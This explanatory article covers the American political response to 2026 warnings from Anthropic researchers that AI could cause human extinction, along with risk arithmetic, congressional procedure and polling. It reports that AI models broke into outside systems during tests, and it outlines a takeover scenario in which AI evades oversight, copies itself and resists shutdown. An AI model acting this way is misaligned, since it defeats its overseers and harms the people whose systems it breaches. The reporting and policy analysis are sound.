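# How American politics has responded to warnings that AI could kill humans within a decade

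## The September 2026 warnings and how Congress makes a binding rule

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him within hours, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. According to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report, Democrats and Republicans in Congress were calling for new rules on AI by the end of that week. President Donald Trump said he did not share the concern, according to the same report.

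Until then the companies had relied largely on voluntary commitments, which no law compels them to keep. One example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A binding rule is a legal requirement that a government can enforce with penalties or orders. Creating one at the federal level normally takes an act of Congress.

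### What the three researchers claimed

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had done this for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for only the last four months at Anthropic. His posts accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to The Next Web, he argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate against the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He thought private companies should not make a decision of this size alone. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a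 software developer's blog, quotes a later part of the thread in which Coxon wrote that a remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He called Coxon "correct" and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduced his text the next morning.

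Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can supervise AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He said that more senior employees tend to worry more, and that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible developers. Researchers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, he wrote, but cannot robustly align them. He described the plan, so far as one exists, as making AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

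The posts make separate claims about what developers believe, how likely extinction is, when it might come and how it would happen, and the evidence for these claims is uneven. None of the three wrote that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030, although the posts are easy to blend into that claim and paddo came close to it in a summary that attached Hubinger's figure to "this decade".

The claim about belief has the strongest support. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders think. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The belief also extends beyond companies with shares to sell. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling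 with our lives"* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Marks's remark about senior staff is weaker evidence because it rests on his own impression of his colleagues.

The three differ on timing. Coxon's "end of the decade" leaves about four years, and Marks spoke of the next few years. Neither gave a probability. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. The difference matters because Congress may need several years to pass a law and put it into force.

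The claims are thinnest on how AI would come to kill people. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Gaydio quotes him as saying that this "is happening faster than we thought". If the process outran human understanding, people might end up with a system that they could neither predict nor control. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said this trend was heading towards full self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their successors on their own, but did not say that AI had reached that point.

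Hubinger did not spell out how a system that nobody controls would go on to kill everyone, as GDN Online observed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave the usual account, in which the system evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown, and then develops a biological weapon or cripples the infrastructure that people depend on. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment. Axios quoted him as saying that "most people could die" after that. Even without a loss of control, people could deliberately use AI to make weapons. Most bills in Congress cover that danger under catastrophic risk, which means mass-casualty harms such as AI-aided biological or nuclear weapons and, in some bills, loss of control. Extinction risk, the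 chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans, is narrower.

Some scholars doubt that AI will improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that a system able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people have reason to fear more capable AI. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume and that, if so, regulators should work harder on AI's other dangers. His argument depends on AI systems having their own goals, as the people issuing the warnings also fear, and on the possibility that a successor might not share those goals.

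### What 10% in ten years means

Suppose that the risk is the same every year, and call it r. Humanity survives ten years with probability (1 − r) multiplied by itself ten times, and a 10% chance of extinction means that this product equals 0.9:

(1 − r)^10 = 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or 1 in 95. Attaching Hubinger's number to Coxon's date, the end of 2030, is a significant error because it more than doubles the yearly figure, to about 2.4%.

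Assuming a constant yearly risk simplifies the arithmetic but does not fit Hubinger's own reasoning. If present models pose little danger and superintelligence would pose a great deal, the risk is close to zero now and rises later. With no risk for five years and an even risk over the next five, a 10% total would mean about 2.1% a year in the second period. One can also split the estimate into the chance that somebody builds superintelligence within the decade and the chance that it then kills everyone. A 50% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the second give 10%, and so do 20% and 50%. Two people could therefore agree on Hubinger's total but disagree about much of what a law would have to address. Hubinger published no such breakdown, and "more than 10%" is only a lower limit.

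The figure is a personal judgement, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI from which to calculate a rate, as an insurer does with house fires. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has given 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people are also not always estimating the same event, because some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

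Waiting will not settle much about how large the risk is. Someone might think today that the risk over the decade is equally likely to be zero or 10%. If everyone is still alive after ten years, that person's confidence that the risk was zero should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because survival was likely either way.

The 10% figure also means different things to AI researchers and to the public. Axios suggested that researchers can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Other people hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Lawmakers mostly heard it as that kind of warning. Their reading is defensible, since governments regulate aircraft and reactors against far smaller risks, though they have engineering data for those.

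### Whether the warnings are credible

Critics first questioned the timing of the warnings. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own. Critics said both companies were talking up the power of their products to raise their valuations and hoped to invite regulation that only large incumbents could bear. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing", but GDN Online reported that she also said she would plead with investors to stay away from a company with such values.

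Coxon responded by pointing to his own finances. He told Axios that Anthropic's employees receive no equity until they have worked there for six months, and that he left two months short of that, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. He did still hold equity in OpenAI. His lost equity also tells us nothing about the motives of Hubinger and Marks, who remained Anthropic employees. A better defence of them is that the message would have been a strange one to plan, because, as the news site The State of AI argued, no underwriter wants a headline about an alignment lead with no plan in the weeks before a share sale. In a statement to City AM, Anthropic's spokesperson answered Coxon by praising the company's safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, has testified to Canadian parliamentarians that such fears go back decades,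 before either company existed, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the record on openparliament.ca. All this makes a co-ordinated marketing stunt improbable, but the people making the forecast could be sincere and still be wrong.

Other critics accepted that Coxon was sincere but asked for evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had produced no emails, no screenshots and no example of an executive ignoring a warning sign, which left regulators with little to act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, predicted that fear without specifics would lead to "terrible policy". Coxon's own account partly supports the critics. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried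 about what the pressure to race would do later. That is a forecast about incentives, which the company's internal records could not prove even if he had published them.

VandeHei and Allen, the Axios journalists who reported the three posts together, conceded that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise". They still thought it reckless to dismiss the warnings, because people inside these companies see models that the public doesn't, and dozens of these insiders had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations. This is a good reason to trust insiders on how fast the technology is moving, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, since nobody inside the companies has seen one.

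The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attacks the technical premise. He believes language models are too uneven and limited for agents built on them to become superintelligent on their own. He describes such an agent as an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, records the result and repeats. The worrying agents are a narrow class with hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, few checks on their actions, and days to run unsupervised. He argues that companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. He still thinks such agents could do great harm without being superintelligent, and he suggests that it might be Congress's turn to act.

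That summer's incidents had given the public a concrete example of rogue AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic announced at about the same time that Claude models had got into real outside systems during evaluations, and both companies paused some of their testing while they added monitoring (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Marks cited the break-ins in his post and stressed that no one had asked the models to do this. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), described something less sinister than a planned escape, though still troubling. The models' instructions said the exercise was a simulation, a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet,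 and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. None of this involved self-improvement, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report had concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. But people who had thought of rogue AI as science fiction now knew of a case in which software had left its test environment and done what would be a crime for a person. Forlini gave this as one reason Coxon's posts spread so far.

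Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, on paddo's count. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) applied Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it, whatever the evidence behind it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the post's reach is poor evidence of whether its warning is true. The views did bring political attention, but that is only a first step in Congress.

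### How a bill becomes a binding rule

Any senator or representative can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee, whose chair belongs to the majority party and decides whether the committee takes it up. If it does, members meet for a markup, where they amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who never schedules a markup can stop a bill without anyone having to vote against it. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee, which Texas Republican Ted Cruz chaired in September 2026, handles much AI legislation.

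After a bill clears committee, it needs floor time, which party leaders control. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and his leadership team largely choose which bills come up, and a simple majority of those voting is enough to pass one. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has similar control over the schedule but much less over whether a bill passes.

Senate rules set no general limit on debate, so opponents can hold up a bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes three-fifths of all senators, or sixty when no seats are vacant. Only then can the Senate vote on the bill itself, which needs a simple majority. A special procedure for budget bills avoids the sixty-vote threshold, but it excludes provisions whose effect on spending or revenue is merely incidental, which would rule out most safety requirements for AI developers. Even a bill with sixty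 supporters can take up a lot of the Senate's time. Senators must wait a day between filing a motion to end debate and voting on it, and up to thirty more hours of debate can follow. They may have to go through these steps twice, once to take up the bill and again to bring it to a final vote. A majority leader who also has nominations and spending bills to schedule would have to make an AI bill a high priority to give it that time.

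The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass the bill at once, and if nobody objects, it passes, sometimes within a minute and with almost no one in the room. A single objection blocks the request, so the method suits uncontroversial bills. Senators who try it on a contested bill mostly do so to make an opponent object in public.

The House and Senate must pass identical text before a bill goes to the President, who can sign it into law or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so in practice a large part of the President's own party must vote against him. If the President does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned and prevented its return, in which case it fails. An act may bind companies directly or order a federal agency to write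 the detailed rules, which takes longer.

In September 2026 Republicans held the presidency, the Senate and, narrowly, the House. They had begun that Congress with 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so even a bill with every Republican's support needed seven votes from the other side to reach 60, and a Democratic bill needed far more. Little time was left to pass one. The House was in recess the week Coxon resigned, and the midterm elections followed on 3 November. After them came the lame-duck session, when the outgoing Congress still sits. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors must reintroduce it and start again from the committee stage.

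## How concern about extinction spread among Democrats and Republicans

When Jacob Coxon told Congress that AI could kill everyone, executives and researchers had already been giving it the same warning for more than three years. Lawmakers responded with hearings, private forums and reports, but by September 2026 they had passed no binding rule on extinction risk or on catastrophic risk more broadly.

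### Hearings, forums and stalled bills from 2023 to August 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal read out a line from an old essay in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Altman also proposed a new agency to license the most capable models.

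Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Verma (2023) reported it in The Washington Post the same day, in *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts*. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, also signed. The signatories didn't propose a particular law, so the statement was easy to sign, but Congress had nothing to vote on.

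Blumenthal and Hawley went further than most of their colleagues. In July 2023 they heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. In September they published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced models, but the Senate never voted on it.

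Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, preferred to educate senators first. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed-door forums, including one on "doomsday scenarios". At the opening session he asked the executives and advocates whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Hawley stayed away, complaining that the Senate was taking private advice from monopolists. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. It also asked committees to study the risks of human-level AI, but proposed no specific requirements for developers.

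Philanthropic money supported some of the early interest. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, technology specialists who work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained in 2023 that the foundation's money was shifting Washington's attention towards speculative dangers and away from harms that AI was already causing. The funding may explain why the subject reached some offices early, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

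In 2024 a few more members of Congress took up the subject. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed federal oversight of models that could help someone develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. They introduced a bill in December, but it lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. In the House, Lieu and the California Republican Jay Obernolte led a task force that published a long, nonbinding report the same month. In September 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that leading companies were seriously trying to build AI at least as capable as humans, and that the worst outcome could be literal human extinction. Her testimony was close to what Coxon wrote two years later, but it drew a tiny fraction of the attention.

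The mood in 2025 was less favourable to regulation. Altman, who had asked for licensing two years before, told Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee in May that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In April Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but no comparable law on catastrophic risk followed. In June Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said at a House hearing on China that no company, American or Chinese, should release AI until people know it is safe. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September to have the government test advanced models. In December Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, set up a party commission on AI. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, welcomed the commission in a statement from her office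 and complained that House Republicans had been "largely MIA" on the subject.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, took the argument to a larger audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that he had recently appeared in a viral video on the threat of superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. Break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models that summer gave members of Congress an actual event to respond to. On 10 August, 19 House members led by Greg Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with Altman and Amodei, according to MeriTalk. They wrote that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine", Common Dreams reported. Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg the same day, telling them to pause development. Soon afterwards, The Next Web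 reported that there had been no hearing, subpoena or rule.

### The week after Coxon's resignation

The day after Coxon's post, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote that Congress "needs to convene a special session on AI". She was the most prominent Republican to demand quick action, though she did not propose any particular rule. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described members as frantically seeking answers and still at the stage of "concepts of a plan".

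Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Ruben Gallego, the state's other Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Sanders announced that he and Casar would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

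Lieu promoted his existing bill, which would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human could use to shut an AI system down. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, sounded quite different that week, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Moran evidently did not see his support for the bill, one of the more forceful ideas in Congress, as a reason to rush or to hold the industry back.

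Cruz also spoke about the danger, pointing to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on the television programme *The View*, Reuters reported. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had been waiting a year for action on their testing bill, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

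Solender's first report, on 11 September, found that dozens of lawmakers had called for action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Axios reported the same day on a letter urging Johnson to cancel the coming recess. Democratic support soon grew, and *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 September 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's members in the House, had signed a letter asking him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes House Democrats who wanted the recess delayed. They conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need to act.

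Few Republicans joined the calls for urgent action. On 16 September ten members of the House, seven Democrats and three Republicans, sent their leaders a separate letter calling for urgent legislation. The Republicans were Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). With Luna and Hawley, that makes five of the about 270 Republicans in the two chambers who publicly pressed Congress to act soon, though reporters may have missed a few. Cruz, Moran and some others also favoured some legislation but didn't ask for speed. Even on a generous count, the Democrats calling for action outnumbered the Republicans by ten to one or more.

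A member of Congress can call for AI safeguards without fearing extinction. The ten House members wrote of "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" and said critical infrastructure and the financial system were at stake. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote about AI agents hacking into public websites. Coxon's post seems to have given members the occasion to act, and the summer's hacking a reason they were more comfortable putting in writing. Members who cite the hacking can point to victims and an investigation, and they don't have to defend a forecast of extinction.

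Oz Amram, who runs a website that tracks lawmakers' statements on AI risk, later tried to measure belief more directly by assessing the members of the Congress that meets in January 2027. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026), he found that 42 senators and 120 representatives had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. He singled out Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who was challenging Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats and who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today". The numbers are rough because Anthropic's Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but far fewer of the House results. He was also grading remarks, which commit a politician to much less than a vote does. Even taken at face value, 42 senators is 18 short of the sixty needed to end debate.

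### Different reasons and different laws

Members who agreed that something must be done had different dangers in mind, and their reasons often point to different laws.

For many members of Congress, the concern was national security. The ten House members wrote that the recent incidents had "profound implications for economic and national security". Someone who sees AI mainly as a weapon, or as a tool for attacking banks and power stations, will want the government to test what a model can do before an adversary finds out. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give that testing to the Energy Department. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But the same concern makes a pause harder to accept, because a member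 worried about China's weapons will not want American companies to stop while Chinese ones carry on.

Fear of losing control of AI leads to stronger proposals than fear of misuse does. Lieu expressed this fear as early as January 2023, in a New York Times essay headlined "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out." If the danger is a system that nobody can stop, testing helps only if someone has the power to act on a bad result. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Sanders wants companies to stop before such a system exists, which would make little sense to a member who fears only misuse.

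Distrust of large technology companies is probably the most widely shared feeling, but it doesn't reliably predict how someone will vote. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told the Senate on 15 September that her colleagues had to "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants". She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Cruz distrusts the same companies but suspects that they want strong standards as protection from smaller competitors. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote a broad safety bill with Obernolte, is also suspicious of secrecy, and wanted the Commerce Department rather than the security agencies to be responsible for AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". The three best-known bipartisan bills would therefore assign the work to three different departments, Commerce, Energy and Homeland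 Security.

Other members came to the subject through concerns about jobs and families. Sanders argued in 2025 that AI and robots would let corporations wipe out tens of millions of decent jobs. On 7 August 2026 Casar introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, and The Next Web reported that he had also suggested a tax on AI companies. Hawley has talked more about children. When he and Blumenthal proposed in October 2025 to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, he said that chatbots befriend children "using fake empathy". AI can cause these harms without being superintelligent, so the proposed remedies are taxes, worker protections and age limits, which would do little about a system that had escaped human control. But these issues bring in members who would never join a campaign about extinction, and those members may be more willing to support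 a safety bill once they accept that AI companies need outside supervision.

Hawley has also given the clearest moral objection. He told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that "Americanism" and the "transhumanist revolution" could not coexist. Transhumanists hope to use technology to take people beyond human physical and mental limits. People who object on moral, and often religious, grounds believe it is wrong to try to build a successor to humanity, even if the machines turn out to be safe. That belief leads logically to a prohibition, which brings some religious conservatives close to the position of Sanders, who starts from a hostility to billionaires. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Trahan also spoke there and said her own bill should "just be the start".

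### The doubters' arguments

Two weeks after Coxon's post, several Republican senators were openly scornful. Cruz told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means using government to win profits that open competition would not provide. Cruz had spoken of catastrophic risks on television not long before, but the two remarks are compatible, because he can accept that AI needs some rules and still suspect the companies that ask for strict ones. His suspicion has a sound basis in economics, since a licence costs a start-up far more, relative to its income, than it costs OpenAI. The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only to the largest developers.

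Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked him to regulate them really wanted no competition. He added that people should not be building something that would kill their own families. Many people outside politics had the same reaction to Coxon, and it is reasonable to ask anyone who stays in the job why they do. Fear of less careful rivals may be an excuse for staying, but if it is genuine, we can infer little from the builders' behaviour about whether they believe their own warnings.

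Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". He saw no need to slow down, because China was not slowing down, and wanted the companies' engineers to concentrate on safety instead. Speaker Johnson called the fears of extinction overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

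Johnson opposes the United States slowing down alone because he believes a rival would overtake it. Coxon and his colleagues think self-regulation fails because the same would happen to a company. The weak point in Johnson's argument is that anyone who accepts this reasoning for countries needs to explain why it does not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters of a national pause also need to explain what would stop China from overtaking the United States, since an American law cannot do that by itself.

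Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, took a position in between. He rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" but wanted industry to work out its own rules first, in an effort he compared to the Manhattan Project. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Unlike Johnson, Tillis provided for consequences when a company broke the rules. The weakness of his approach is that it could take too long, since Marks thought the danger might arrive within a few years.

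The doubters also included the most senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In this lawmaker's experience, people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Members of Congress hear many warnings of disaster, mostly from people who want something, so heavily discounting the most extreme is a sensible habit. It works poorly for a danger without precedent, because a true warning would sound just as extreme as a false one. The lawmaker still thought that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI. It is unclear how many other Democrats privately agreed that Coxon was wrong, since with 107 colleagues signing a letter and an election seven weeks away, they had little to gain by saying so.

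### How bipartisan the response was

Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat, said on 17 September that "this is not a Republican or Democratic issue". Joint sponsorship offered plenty of support for her claim. Hawley had worked with Blumenthal, Lieu with Moran, and Trahan with Obernolte. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was drafting a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Solender reported that Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were also founding a caucus for small AI businesses that hoped to begin work on a federal framework. Joint sponsorship matters because most bills need sixty votes in the Senate, but two sponsors give only a slight indication of where the other votes might come from.

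A bill's sponsors do not necessarily speak for their parties. When Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft of their bill in June 2026, the three Democrats who chair Jeffries's AI commission publicly rejected it. Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey wrote that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bill itself in July. By mid-September Jeffries was citing Trahan's work as an example of his party's work on AI, though Roll Call found that some Democrats still disliked the bill because it would override certain state laws. Nearly all Democrats therefore supported acting on AI, but they were far from agreeing on any one bill.

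Republican senators met for their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's resignation, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth. Gold and Wu (2026) had written the day before, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, "There is no consensus." McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw a broader willingness to regulate among lawmakers but doubted that anything would happen quickly. Both descriptions can be right, because many more members than before were willing to support some rule but had not agreed on which.

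Party leaders were divided as well. Jeffries, Clark and Pete Aguilar, the third-ranking House Democrat, pressed for action, but as leaders of the minority they could not bring a bill to the floor. Many of their members were already talking about 2027. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be a top priority in the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. Such remarks gave Democrats a good campaign argument, but also a reason for Republicans to treat the subject as a Democratic issue.

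The Senate's Republican leaders were less dismissive than Johnson, but not eager. Thune called the bill he was writing with Klobuchar the "right approach" and said he would see whether it "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote soon and pointed to other priorities. In the House, the only related measure Johnson planned to bring up before the recess was a narrow bill on data centres. He let the recess begin on schedule. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he appeared with Trump and a group of AI executives at the White House on 29 September, where he promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

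## What the public believes, and what campaigners ask for

The House began its recess without voting on AI safeguards, although most Americans told pollsters they wanted stronger ones. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and want the government to restrain it, but still vote based on other issues, such as the price of groceries. In 2026 large majorities saw some danger in AI and wanted rules, but in a poll that summer only 6% of voters put it among their two most important issues.

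### How many people think AI could end humanity

The polling company Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's post. Express News (2026), a Pakistani outlet, gave the sample as 2,064 adults, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also covered the poll. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small and 7% saw none. A headline could therefore accurately report that 78% saw at least a small risk, that 63% saw at least a moderate one, or that 17% thought destruction almost certain.

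Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that a much smaller share, 27%, thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June.

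These results are compatible. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that the chance of extinction within ten years is a little over 10% could tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, and tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. People may be concerned about an event because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. The share of Americans who expect AI to end humanity is probably much closer to 17% or 27% than to 73%.

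Liberals have become more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Liberals and conservatives hardly differed that year, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. That is a bad sign for a bipartisan law, because concern has not grown among the voters most likely to decide Republican primaries.

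Most people are also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac poll. Members of Congress who talk about hacking and weapons rather than extinction are therefore close to public opinion.

### Regulation, slowing down and stopping

Support for rules is much broader than the belief that extinction is likely. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported on an online Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over the four days to 20 September with a margin of error of 3 points. The poll found that 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. It also found that 55% thought slowing AI down would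 be good, while 13% thought it would be bad.

Much of this support existed before Coxon resigned. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.

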